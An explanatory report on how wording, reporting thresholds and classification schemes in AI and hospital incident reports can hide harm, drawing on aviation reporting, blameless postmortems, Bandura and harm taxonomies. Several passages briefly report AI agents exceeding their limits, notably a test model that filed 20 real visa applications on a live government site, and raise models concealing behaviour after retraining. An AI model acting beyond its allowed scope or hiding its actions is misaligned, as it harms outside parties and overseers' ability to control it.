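# Wording and classification in AI incident reports, and what they can hide

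## What an AI incident report contains and where harm can drop out of it

An incident report is a record of an event that caused or could have caused harm, written so that other people can respond to it or learn from it. Hospitals and airlines have kept such records for decades. An AI incident report covers an event in which an AI system played a part, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian or an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself and doesn't only answer questions) breaking into a computer. The writer has to choose words to describe what happened, and usually categories to classify it. Those choices determine what a later reader can find out, including whether anyone was hurt.

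A hazard is something that could lead to harm, such as a loose stair. A near miss is an event that could have hurt someone but did not, as when a person trips on the stair and catches the rail. In the narrow sense, an incident is an event that does cause harm, such as a fall on the stair, though many organisations also use the word for near misses. Severity is a grade for how bad an event was (actual severity) or could have been (potential severity). The near miss on the stair would score zero for actual severity but perhaps quite high for potential severity.

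Organisations define "incident" differently, even within one field. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, uses "incident" for a safety event that reached a patient, whether or not it caused harm, and "near miss" for one that did not reach the patient. Pennsylvania law, according to the Pennsylvania Bulletin, uses "incident" for an event that could have injured a patient but didn't, and "serious event" for one that did. A researcher who used Pennsylvania's "incidents" to count injured patients would be counting events in which no patient was injured.

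### Who writes the reports and who reads them

In a hospital, the first report often comes from someone who was there, such as the nurse or pharmacist involved in a medication error. The hospital's safety staff read it first. PSNet's *Reporting Patient Safety Events* (2019), an introduction for health workers, describes voluntary reporting systems that are generally confidential and that physicians mostly do not use. Some reports then go to a state authority. Until recently, there was no central place specifically for reporting clinical AI errors. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes how ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, opened its reporting network to these errors, including near misses, in August 2026.

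At an AI company, the person writing an incident report usually works for the organisation whose system went wrong. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies now largely decide how, when and what to report. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, shows how many audiences one event can have. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing, told to fill out a practice copy of a US government form, had found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The State Department needed to know what had entered its system, the White House wanted a process for flagging such events, and the public wanted to know whether to worry. Hoefer adds that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, is also very useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor.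 A company therefore has a reason to write carefully even when it has nothing it wants to hide.

Guidance for these writers is new. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary document, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA treat telling the affected parties, the government and the public as separate tasks. They also define a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits its operator set. As Hoefer notes, such an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. That is sensible for catching trouble early, but it also means that a full description of a control incident may not mention any harmed people, because there may not be any.

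Regulators mostly read reports that other people write on forms the regulators design. Volunteer databases can only use what somebody has already made public. The best known is the AI Incident Database, whose editors write short entries based on news stories, court filings and other public documents. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to write one neutral paragraph of about 500 characters covering the event, the AI system's part in it, who or what it harmed, and any important immediate response. (In that database an "incident report" is one of the source documents and the editors' own entry is an "incident ID", which confuses newcomers.) Because they rely on public sources, such databases lack logs of what the system did, details of the system itself, and information about the tools it could use, according to *Incident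 Analysis for AI Agents* (2025).

Who submits reports and who receives them are therefore design decisions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes them among seven such decisions, along with whether near misses qualify, whether reporters can stay anonymous and what happens after a report arrives.

### The usual parts

Most reports have a free-text narrative and a set of coded fields. The fields normally cover the cause category (what kind of failure produced the event), the type of harm, its severity, the people affected and the corrective action (what the organisation did afterwards).

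Incident report forms vary a good deal. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares forms from the European Commission, the OECD (an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries) and CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. The Commission first asks open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definite answer for a final report. The OECD offers labels from the outset, including human error, intentional misuse and overreliance on the system. An open question with little guidance can produce an empty answer, while a list of labels encourages a writer who doesn't yet know the cause to pick whichever looks closest.

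Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that tries to separate observation from explanation. The narrative box asks for what the system did or failed to do and tells the writer to avoid causal explanations. Suspected causes go in a later box, where the writer can tick several or tick "unknown". The writer also marks dates and numbers of people as known, estimated or unknown. This marking probably matters a lot, because a writer who cannot enter "unknown" may well enter zero.

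Proposals agree more on the minimum a report should contain. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gathered 88 candidate fields from four existing resources and kept 29, seven of them mandatory. The OECD's mandatory fields include a description, the type of harm, its severity and the AI system's connection to the event. CSET wants much the same information in a mandatory report, plus technical data and the surrounding circumstances. Corrective action gets the least attention, and Perset and colleagues expressly give no guidance on what to do after an incident.

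### Four ways for harm to drop out

The simplest way for harm to drop out of a report is through wording. A writer can use a euphemism, a milder or vaguer expression in place of the plain one ("adverse outcome" for a death). Or the writer can leave out who did something, as in "records were deleted". Linguists call this agent deletion, where "agent" is the grammatical term for the doer and does not refer to AI agents. The harm may still be in the sentence, but only readers who already know about it can see it.

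Classification can also obscure harm, even when the wording is blunt. Most harmful events have several causes, and a form with room for only one forces a choice. Suppose a clinician follows a wrong recommendation from software and the hospital files the result under human error. The patient's injury is recorded, but the incident isn't included in the hospital's total for software faults.

Harm can also drop out at reporting thresholds, the criteria an event must meet before a rule requires anyone to report it. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), followed 94 harm events that hospitals had already noticed and entered in their own systems. Federal or state rules required outside reporting for only 15 of them, and the hospitals reported 5 of those. The thresholds therefore kept 79 harms from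 outside view, and non-compliance kept back another 10. AI law currently has a comparable gap. According to Fischer and Presta, no AI breakout so far has clearly met the threshold for mandatory reporting under US state laws.

Finally, the form may have no field for the harm, or none for what connects it to an AI system. In the European Commission's form, the questions about who was affected concentrate on users of the system, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, but AI systems can also hurt many people who don't use them. Hospitals keep good records of patients but poor ones of software. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), which collects event reports from Pennsylvania's hospitals, found very few that described AI as a cause or contributing factor. It warned that the true number could be higher, because its analysts may miss the AI's role if the reporter doesn't mention it, and the reporter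 may not know that the device contained any. It asks staff to write "AI" and the product's name in the narrative. Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, is adding a flag to its safety reports for the involvement of an AI or algorithm, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*. A flag is better for reporters who forget to mention AI, but it doesn't help those who don't know that AI was involved.

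None of this requires an intent to deceive. The best evidence comes from HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, for which the inspector general's staff took harm events they had identified themselves and checked whether the hospitals had any trace of them. For about half there was none, in the incident reports or in any other monitoring system. In many cases the hospital's staff did not think of the event as harm, or explained that recording it was not standard practice, and often the reason was that the hospital defined harm narrowly. Some people do hide things, of course. But a narrow definition in the hands of honest staff is enough to lose a great many injured patients. (It was worse before: TechTarget puts the missing share at 86% in the inspector general's 2012 work, against 49% in the latest.)

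### An invented case

This report uses the following invented case more than once, with the same details each time. A hospital uses an AI triage tool, bought from a software company, to decide how urgently each arriving patient needs a doctor. The tool rates one patient low risk. She waits five hours and is left with a permanent impairment that earlier treatment would have prevented. In the same month, nurses correct 40 similar ratings before anyone is hurt.

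Here is a report on it for the hospital's board, in mild language with nobody in it:

> Prioritisation of one patient was suboptimal and assessment was delayed. An adverse outcome was noted. Processes have been reviewed.

Every word in the paragraph is defensible, but a board member reading it would not learn that the delay lasted five hours, that the impairment is permanent, or that software produced the rating. The paragraph also doesn't identify anyone the board member could question.

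The next version hides none of the harm:

> The patient waited five hours and now has a permanent impairment. Cause category: staff error (no reassessment while waiting). Action: retraining for triage nurses.

A nurse may have been wrong not to check on the patient again, in which case the label is accurate but incomplete. When the safety committee adds up causes at the end of the year, it will count this event as another staff error and pay for more training. If the software company asks its customers for a list of faults in the tool, this event won't be on it, and the tool will keep rating patients the same way.

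Now suppose that the hospital records only events that injure someone:

> The AI triage tool rated a patient low risk. She waited five hours and now has a permanent impairment. The hospital has no other reports of this fault.

This report describes the patient and the tool frankly, but a regulator reading it would still think the event was a one-off. The hospital's staff knew of at least 41 bad ratings in a month, and the other 40 patients were protected because a nurse happened to disagree with the computer. Whether those 40 belong in a report depends on whose definition the hospital uses. Under AHRQ's definition, they look like near misses because the errors never reached the patients. Atherton and McGregor's definition of a near harm is stricter. It requires something independent of the system to prevent the outcome, and a built-in safeguard that works as designed usually does not qualify.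 If the hospital had made the nurses' check part of the triage process, an editor could reasonably leave out all 40. If the rule covered only deaths, the woman's case would be left out too.

The last version is on a form that the software company sends to its customers:

> Product: triage tool. Service interruption: none. Data loss: none. Users affected: 0.

The users are the nurses and doctors, who were not harmed. The form has no place for the patient because she never used the software. The company's engineers would conclude that their product had few problems that month. A conscientious nurse might mention the patient in a comments box if she found one. *FLARE-AI* (2026), an audit of existing AI reporting forms, notes that people can use free-text fields to add information that no one requested. These fields can partly make up for a badly designed form, but only when somebody thinks to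 use them.

Some of these reports are easier to repair than others. Anyone who knows the facts can rewrite the vague paragraph in a few minutes. An analyst could later move the "staff error" event to a different category if the narrative mentioned the tool, but the version above does not. The 40 corrected ratings cannot be recovered because no one wrote them down. The zero on the software company's form may be the worst case, since it looks like a finding but comes from a gap in the form.

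People who work on incident reporting disagree about how to prevent this, and most of what they have written concerns two disputes. The first is whether a report should use neutral language, so that the people involved keep reporting, or name the harm and who or what caused it, so that readers know what to act on. The second is about classification. Some want a single shared scheme for all AI incidents, because otherwise nobody can count or compare them, while others would rather keep full narratives and let different analysts sort them in several ways.

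## The case for neutral wording without blame

People who want neutral language in incident reports mostly worry about incidents that go unreported. A pilot or nurse who expects punishment for a mistake has good reason to keep quiet about it, and an organisation can't fix a problem it doesn't know about. On this view, a harsh report discourages colleagues who read it from filing the next one.

One argument for punishment is that people who know they could face a sentence for carelessness have an extra motive to take care. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a Global Aviation Information Network working group of airlines, regulators and unions, quotes this argument from the American Law Institute. It also quotes the reply that a careless person hasn't noticed the risk, so the threat has little effect. Hardly anyone in this debate wants to excuse sabotage, and the disagreement is about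 honest mistakes. Much of it depends on whether people report more when they feel safe, and the best evidence on that comes from aviation.

### How NASA collects reports from pilots

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

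The first crew warned their employer, so fear didn't keep them quiet. Fear became a problem when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, wanted to collect such warnings from everybody, because the FAA also punishes pilots. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised this would put pilots off reporting. So the FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run it since April 1976.

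Anyone involved in aviation can send in a report. Airline and air taxi pilots sent a little over half of the 8,846 that arrived in February 2026, and the rest came from private pilots, flight attendants, controllers, mechanics and others. In return, the reporter gets a limited immunity, whose terms appear in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

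- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she reported to NASA within ten days.

Two analysts, typically retired or working aviation professionals, read each report within five working days and give it a first classification. If several people have reported the same event, the analysts combine their reports into one record. They pick out the reports that need closer study and code them using a fixed classification scheme. Analysts can telephone the reporter if something is unclear. The system is confidential rather than anonymous because NASA has to know who wrote the report until it has finished asking questions.

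Then NASA removes the identities. It returns the top of the form, with the reporter's name and a date stamp, to the reporter, who can use it as proof of having reported if the FAA later learns of the violation from someone else. NASA checks the coding, puts the anonymised record in a public database and destroys the original.

When a report describes a continuing hazard, ASRS analysts alert whoever can fix it, because ASRS has no authority to fix anything itself. After a 2023 alert about ramp procedures at Charlotte airport, an FAA representative replied that a ramp controller had given the crew incorrect instructions and that the airport was working with its controllers to prevent a repeat. The reply identifies the error and the job of the person who made it, but not the controller's name, which nobody needed.

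ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, and by April 2026 NASA said it usually received more than 10,000 a month. ASRS has issued over 8,150 alerts from about 2.3 million reports, roughly one for every 280. These numbers show that people will report many of their own mistakes under the right conditions. They don't reliably measure how often events happen, because reporting is voluntary, and SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against using them that way. NASA also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

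### Denmark's law of 2001

Denmark's rules changed twice within a few years, which allows a comparison that the American system doesn't. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) describes the first change from inside the Danish aviation authority. In 1997 a freedom of information request forced the authority to reveal what was in its incident reports, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level.

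Parliament then voted unanimously for a new law, in force from August 2001. It made reporting compulsory, banned the authorities from disclosing reports and barred prosecution based on them. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) lists limits to this immunity, including a 72-hour deadline and exceptions for accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse. An employer may still retrain a controller or take one off duty, but only for safety, not as a penalty. Leaking a reporter's identity is an offence.

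Danish air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the first year under it, according to the Global Aviation Information Network. These totals overstate the law's effect. The most important reports concern losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, and those roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Most of the other new reports covered kinds of event that had previously gone unreported. Pilots' reports of operational problems rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

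A tripling is still a large effect, but the law made it an offence not to report at the same time as it made reporting safe, and nobody can tell from these figures which change did more. The earlier fall is better evidence about the effect of fear. As far as Christensen's account goes, the only change in 1997 was that reporters could no longer count on secrecy, and the number of reports fell by half.

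Danish analysts also noticed many cases in the new reports in which an aircraft had strayed, or nearly strayed, onto a runway. They traced the problem mostly to leisure pilots at a single airport with a complicated layout. The authority ran a campaign, and reports of runway incursions in private flying fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. A real improvement seems more likely than a drop in reporting, because total reports averaged about 3,700 a year over the period.

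Immunity won't bring in every missing report. Hudson's *Drawing the Line* gives two other reasons why aviation staff stay silent: they don't want to look unprofessional, and they don't want to bring bad news to people in authority. Immunity also wouldn't change anything for the US hospital staff who didn't think of an event as harm.

### Just culture

Supporters of this approach used to call it "no-blame". James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, wrote in a foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network guide that the term did not account for people who knowingly and repeatedly do dangerous things, and offered no way to separate them from everybody else. His alternative is a "just culture", in which people trust that they can report honest errors safely but also know where the line falls between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. He wrote that in aviation organisations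 that had tried to draw that line, only about 10% of the actions that contributed to bad events turned out to be culpable.

Reason's method for deciding is a series of questions about each unsafe act:

1. Did the person intend both the action and its result?
2. Had the person taken alcohol or drugs, and was there a medical reason?
3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure, and was the procedure workable?
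4. Could someone equally competent and well motivated have made the same error in the same circumstances? Reason calls this the substitution test.
5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts?

A yes to the fourth question usually means that the person is blameless, though a history of errors may point to more training.

Nobody can answer these questions from a report that leaves out the people involved. In the invented hospital case, a nurse did not reassess a patient whom the AI triage tool had rated low risk. A reviewer who reads only "Assessment was delayed" has no one to apply the substitution test to. With a fuller account, the reviewer can apply the test, but the answer isn't obvious. Nurses corrected 40 similar ratings that month, which might suggest that a competent colleague would have caught this one too. But the test requires knowing how many wrong ratings other nurses accepted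 without consequences, and the hospital doesn't have that number.

Organisations also disagree about where to draw the line. New Zealand's aviation regulator draws it at recklessness, meaning that the person consciously ignored an obvious risk. It avoids punishing negligence, where someone failed to notice a risk that they should have noticed. EUROCONTROL's *Just Culture Guidance Material for Interfacing with the Judicial System* (2022) also discusses who should draw the line, and how much say experts in the work should have. A controller who trusts a panel of other controllers may still say nothing if a prosecutor can overrule the panel.

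### The blameless postmortem

Software companies took up the idea after John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, described Etsy's practice in a 2012 essay. He later reposted it on his blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Allspaw drew on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who uses "Bad Apple Theory" to mean the belief that an organisation can get rid of human error by getting rid of the people who make errors.

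Allspaw objects to that theory on practical grounds. When a company punishes an engineer, other engineers stop giving details. Managers then know less about how people actually do the work, faults stay hidden, and the next failure becomes more likely.

Allspaw's remedy requires a lot from the engineer who made the mistake. They give a detailed account of what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected and assumed, and how they understood the order of events. They can do this without fear of punishment, and they then help design the repairs. Allspaw wants to know why the action made sense to them at the time, since they wouldn't have taken it otherwise. He says engineers are off the hook in the sense that they escape punishment, but they are "very much on the hook" for making the company safer.

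Written this way, the invented hospital's report might read:

> The AI triage tool rated the patient low risk. The triage nurse accepted the rating, took it to mean that the patient could safely wait, and did not reassess her during the five-hour wait. The patient now has a permanent impairment.

This wording is neutral in tone and specific. Unlike "staff error", it also gives the hospital a reason to investigate how many other nurses read the rating the same way.

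Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, made the practice standard. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in their handbook, tells writers to assume that everyone had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. It also says that such documents are hard to write, because the format "clearly identifies the actions that led to the incident". The chapter describes an engineer who told a company-wide meeting how a release he had pushed took down a critical service for four minutes. He had reversed the change at once, and he received applause and two small bonuses.

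### How "blameless" turns into "nobody did anything"

The main objection to neutral wording is that writers told to avoid blame remove more than the punishment. They leave out the person, then the act, and end up with "an error occurred". English makes such sentences easy to write. A later section covers the experiments on how readers respond to them.

Google's later workbook chapter, also titled *Postmortem Culture*, praises a model postmortem for explaining "what" went wrong and not "who" caused it. A hurried engineer could easily take that as permission to leave out every human action.

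Supporters of the view reply that this gets the idea backwards. In *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?*, Tom tells fellow software engineers that they have to talk about mistakes and ask why people made them. Google's workbook criticises a sample postmortem for vagueness as well as for finger pointing and insults. The postmortem leaves out details, gives no figures for the size of the outage, proposes to "improve" things without saying how, and assigns hardly any of the repairs to a named owner.

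The real outage behind that sample shows that a blameless account can identify the human or software actor at every step without naming anyone. Google engineers retried a failed job for retiring one rack of machines. The list of machines was empty by then, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as meaning everything. Within minutes the automation had erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide.

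The reply is convincing as an account of what Allspaw and Google asked for. It is less reassuring about how people apply their advice, because it is easier to enforce a template that forbids blame than one that requires a full account. Naming roles ("the on-call engineer") removes most of the difficulty, but it doesn't resolve what happens when a report is shared outside the organization. Colleagues who read a vague internal postmortem can ask who did what, but a customer or an injured patient usually can't. When a company publishes the same wording externally, it is using a protection designed for its staff to protect itself.

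### Safe harbours for AI companies

That matters for AI, where proposals to encourage candour mostly concern companies. In the EU, developers of the most capable models can sign a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This statement is much weaker than the Danish law because it does not promise immunity from fines or lawsuits. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, compares it to the EU's rules on data breaches, under which notifying a regulator does not automatically lead to a penalty, and doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. Companies must still describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the model's part in it.

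A safe harbour would go further by shielding companies that met set conditions from some legal penalties. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed one in 2024 for developers who take part in a reporting scheme. In September 2026, Zaheed Kara recommended piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports, in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Kara would combine the pilots with compulsory reporting of near misses and independent investigations of serious events, so companies would not be free to choose what outsiders learn.

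Others want to keep the threat of lawsuits. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for other rules. The two positions overlap, because the American aviation waiver excludes accidents. A safe harbour modelled on it would cover near misses and minor breaches but leave a company open to lawsuits over serious injuries. The harder problem is that the aviation schemes protect the individual who reports, while a safe harbour for an AI company does not protect an engineer who fears the company unless its conditions include protection for staff.

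### When the actor is a model

The argument for not blaming people assumes that they will withhold information if they fear blame. An AI model has no career or licence to lose, and investigators can read the logs of what it did, provided the developer has kept them (Kara wants rules on which data developers must preserve). So a report can state plainly that a model broke into a server without discouraging any witness. The usual reasons for protecting people still apply to those who set up the test or gave the model its permissions, since their careers could suffer.

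Anthropic appealed to blameless postmortem culture in July 2026, in a case that a later section examines. A company can misapply this approach by extending it to the model and writing that "unexpected behaviour was observed", which hides what the model did. It can also make the mistake of blaming only the model, retraining it and never asking why people had given it so much access.

It is also harder to ask a model Allspaw's question about why an action made sense at the time. Investigators can read any reasoning the model wrote down, but it may not accurately describe what produced the action. Retraining could even affect a model as punishment affects staff, if the model learned to conceal the behaviour instead of stopping it. The aviation evidence can't show whether this happens, because it comes entirely from people.

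## The case for naming the harm and who caused it

The protections that encourage nurses and pilots to speak openly don't help an injured patient unless a document records what the staff said and mentions the patient. People who want plain wording argue that a report has to state who was harmed and whose act caused it. Otherwise, in their view, it protects the organisation and leaves the injured out of the record.

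The strongest argument for naming the harm and who caused it is that the organisation involved usually writes the report, and the injured person seldom sees a draft. Vague wording therefore tends to make the harm look smaller and the organisation less involved, even if every writer is honest, because nobody who would object to an omission takes part in the writing. Since these errors tend in the same direction, they don't cancel out over thousands of reports.

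None of this requires punishing anyone. Allspaw's engineers already describe their own mistakes in detail without facing punishment.

### Bandura's account of moral disengagement

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, studied how ordinary people do harm without feeling guilty. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), he argues that people mostly behave well because they would condemn themselves if they didn't. They can switch off this self-censure by changing how they see the act, their own part in it, its effects or the victim. Three of the mechanisms he describes apply most directly to incident reports.

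Euphemistic labelling makes harmful acts sound harmless. Bandura's examples include the nuclear industry's "energetic disassembly" for an explosion and "normal aberration" for a reactor accident. In the invented hospital case, the board's report does the same by calling the AI triage tool's wrong rating "suboptimal" prioritisation.

Displacement of responsibility means attributing one's own actions to somebody else. In Bandura's main examples, people say they were following orders from above, but he adds that organisations also blame subordinates or dismiss a harmful practice as an isolated incident. AI gives people and organisations more ways to displace responsibility. The software company can write that clinicians make the final decision, the hospital can write that it followed the company's instructions, and both can write that the model behaved unpredictably. All three statements may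 be true, but together they leave nobody responsible for the harm to the patient.

The third mechanism is disregard or distortion of consequences. People avoid finding out what harm they caused, play it down or discredit the evidence. Bandura describes authorities who don't ask obvious questions so that they won't learn the answers. In an incident report, this could appear as "no evidence of harm" from a company that never contacted the patients. He also cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an authority ordered people to give what they believed were electric shocks. Fewer people obeyed fully when they could see and hear the victim suffering. A written description of a permanent impairment is much less immediate than hearing someone in pain, but it conveys the harm more directly than "adverse outcome" does.

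Bandura drew on massacres, executions, arms dealing and laboratory punishments, so applying his account to a safety officer filling in a form is a stretch. The account also can't show that a particular vague sentence is an evasion, since the writer may have copied the phrasing from last month's report.

*The suspension of morality in organisations* (Fida, Skovgaard-Smith and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from ordinary workplaces, based on a survey of 3,050 workers in 113 Italian companies. The survey used statements like "there is no proof of any harm caused by our products" to measure how far workers thought their employer used Bandura's mechanisms. Workers who saw more use of these mechanisms were more likely to stay silent about wrongdoing they had noticed. The correlation was weak between individuals in the same company (0.15) and moderate between companies (0.38). Companies with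 anonymous channels for reporting wrongdoing tended to score lower on disengagement, while those with a code of conduct scored higher. These associations can't establish cause, but the result for anonymous channels suggests that protecting people who report wrongdoing and acknowledging harm may go together.

### Wordings that can hide harm

Each of the forms below is sometimes the right choice. The examples are invented.

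| Form | Example | Accurate when | Misleading when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletion | "Records were deleted." | Nobody yet knows who or what deleted them, and the report states this | Logs show that an AI agent deleted them |
| Technical noun | "Unexpected behaviour"; "a hallucination" | It sits beside a description of what the system did | It replaces the description, for example that a chatbot recommended ten times the safe dose |
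| Hedge | "Your data may have been affected." | The company has investigated and can't tell | The company knows, or hasn't looked |
| Institutional harm first | "The error caused an outage and reputational damage. One patient was also affected." | The organisation suffered the main harm | A person suffered the worst of it |

Agent deletion, which means leaving out who or what performed an action, is different from the passive voice. "Records were deleted by the coding agent" is passive but says what deleted them, while "the records disappeared" is active and doesn't. An editor who looks only for passives would change the first sentence and miss the second.

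"Unexpected behaviour" describes what the developers expected and leaves out what the system did. It can also be false. In the invented hospital, nurses corrected the tool so often that some must have come to expect wrong ratings. "Hallucination" is useful shorthand among engineers for false content that a model presents as true, but it covers both a wrong date in a school essay and a wrong dose that somebody took.

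The best evidence about hedges comes from letters about data breaches. In *You ‘Might’ Be Affected*, Zou, Danino and colleagues (2019) analysed 161 letters that companies sent to American consumers in the first half of 2018. According to Zou's (2019) conference slides on the same research, 70% of the letters hedged about whether the recipient was affected. Companies also often wrote that they had found no evidence of misuse. In an earlier study of the breach at the credit agency Equifax, people complained that "may have been impacted" left them unsure whether they were victims. This matters because other research, cited by Zou and colleagues, found that people are more likely to sign up for fraud protection when they have clear evidence that a breach affected them.

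Some of those companies may not have known whose data the intruders took. They could still have been more precise by writing, "The intruder opened the folder containing your record. We can't tell whether they copied it." The reader then knows what the company has established and what it hasn't.

### The AIAAIC repository

Plain wording fixes one report at a time, but counting injured people across thousands of reports requires categories that record them. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy Repository (AIAAIC) is a public collection of AI-related incidents and controversies, and its harm taxonomy is probably the most deliberate attempt to start with the people affected.

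In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) argue that existing schemes mostly serve policymakers and practitioners, and that members of the public often fail to report harms because they don't know enough about them. To build their own taxonomy, they put out an open call in 2023, which more than 25 volunteers answered. The group surveyed about 50 users of the repository, compared existing taxonomies and used human rights charters to help define the harms. In nine rounds between February and April 2024, members tested the categories by making over 1,000 annotations on 39 real incidents, and revised definitions where they disagreed.

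They call this approach "outside-in". The repository had already gathered more than 1,500 incidents and issues from news stories, court papers and research, and the group fitted its categories to the damage in those cases. An "inside-out" scheme would start with a list of ways a system can fail. For the triage patient, such a scheme might start with "incorrect risk score", which somebody first has to discover, whereas the AIAAIC scheme can start with bodily injury, which is visible even if nobody knows what went wrong in the software.

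The taxonomy has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms:

- Autonomy, which includes impersonation and loss of control over one's own work
- Physical, which covers injury, death and damage to property
- Psychological, such as addiction or trauma
- Reputational, such as libel
- Financial and business, from a person's lost livelihood to a disrupted company
- Human rights and civil liberties, including discrimination and wrongful arrest
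- Societal and cultural, including damage to public health
- Political and economic, such as manipulation of political beliefs
- Environmental

An annotator can record several harms for one incident and marks each as actual or potential. A harm is actual if public sources explicitly state that it occurred, and potential if they suggest that it is reasonably likely. This rule sensibly guards against exaggeration, but it makes the record depend on what the sources state. If a company's announcement omits an injury, the injury won't count as actual until a journalist, a court or the victim describes it.

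When the working group published the taxonomy, only its own members had tested it. They warn that a category can make a harm seem ordinary by grouping it with other harms. They deliberately left out causes because classifying them takes more interpretation, so the taxonomy covers the harm but not whose act caused it.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails* (2025) classifies 202 privacy and ethics incidents from the repository, using categories that include the cause, the entity responsible and the source of the disclosure. Poor organisational decisions and breaches of the law caused many of the incidents. AI developers and the organisations using their systems had disclosed few of them. Failures that only insiders know about were missing or scarce in the data.

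### What general categories lost about children

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how a general classification scheme applies to one group of victims, people under 18. They collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI had plausibly harmed a minor or posed a credible risk of doing so: 1,143 from the OECD's incident monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

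The team began with harm categories from general taxonomies. In a pilot, they found cases that the existing types couldn't describe without losing important detail, so they added types such as sexualisation, sexual exploitation, compulsive use and over-reliance. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents, a third of the total. The AIAAIC taxonomy defines "sexualisation" as sexual interest in a technology. A coder using it to classify an incident involving a fake nude image of a schoolgirl would have to choose a broader type, such as objectification or loss of dignity, so nobody could count these cases separately.

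In one such case, pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into nude images. The girls had never used the app, so someone filling in a form for the number of users harmed could truthfully enter zero, as on the software company's form in the triage case.

An AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. He was not physically injured, so a classification scheme limited to physical injuries would record no harm. Jiao and colleagues coded the harm as a loss of rights and freedoms.

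Their own scheme is also limited, because it allows only one harm to the individual per incident. A 14-year-old died by suicide after spending months talking to a chatbot character, and they coded the harm as loss of life. His growing attachment to the chatbot appears only in the code for what went wrong.

The team attributed 779 incidents mainly to how people deployed, governed or used the systems, and 196 to technical failures of the model. They treat this result as provisional because coders had to choose one main failure for each incident and agreed only moderately (0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.73 for harms). The totals also reflect news coverage, which favours sudden and shocking events over slow ones such as dependence.

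The public reports of 112 incidents didn't contain enough information to classify the harm to an individual. No child's own account appears in the data, because every incident reached the public through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform. The team wants disclosure forms to record the child's age band and whether the child used the system or only appeared in its output.

### Reports from outside the big developers

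Most proposals for compulsory reporting start with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this misses too much. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where its developer can't observe what it does. If an agent built on that model hurts someone, the developer may have nothing to report. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, with rules that consider an agent's autonomy, tools and setting as well as the computing power used to train its model.

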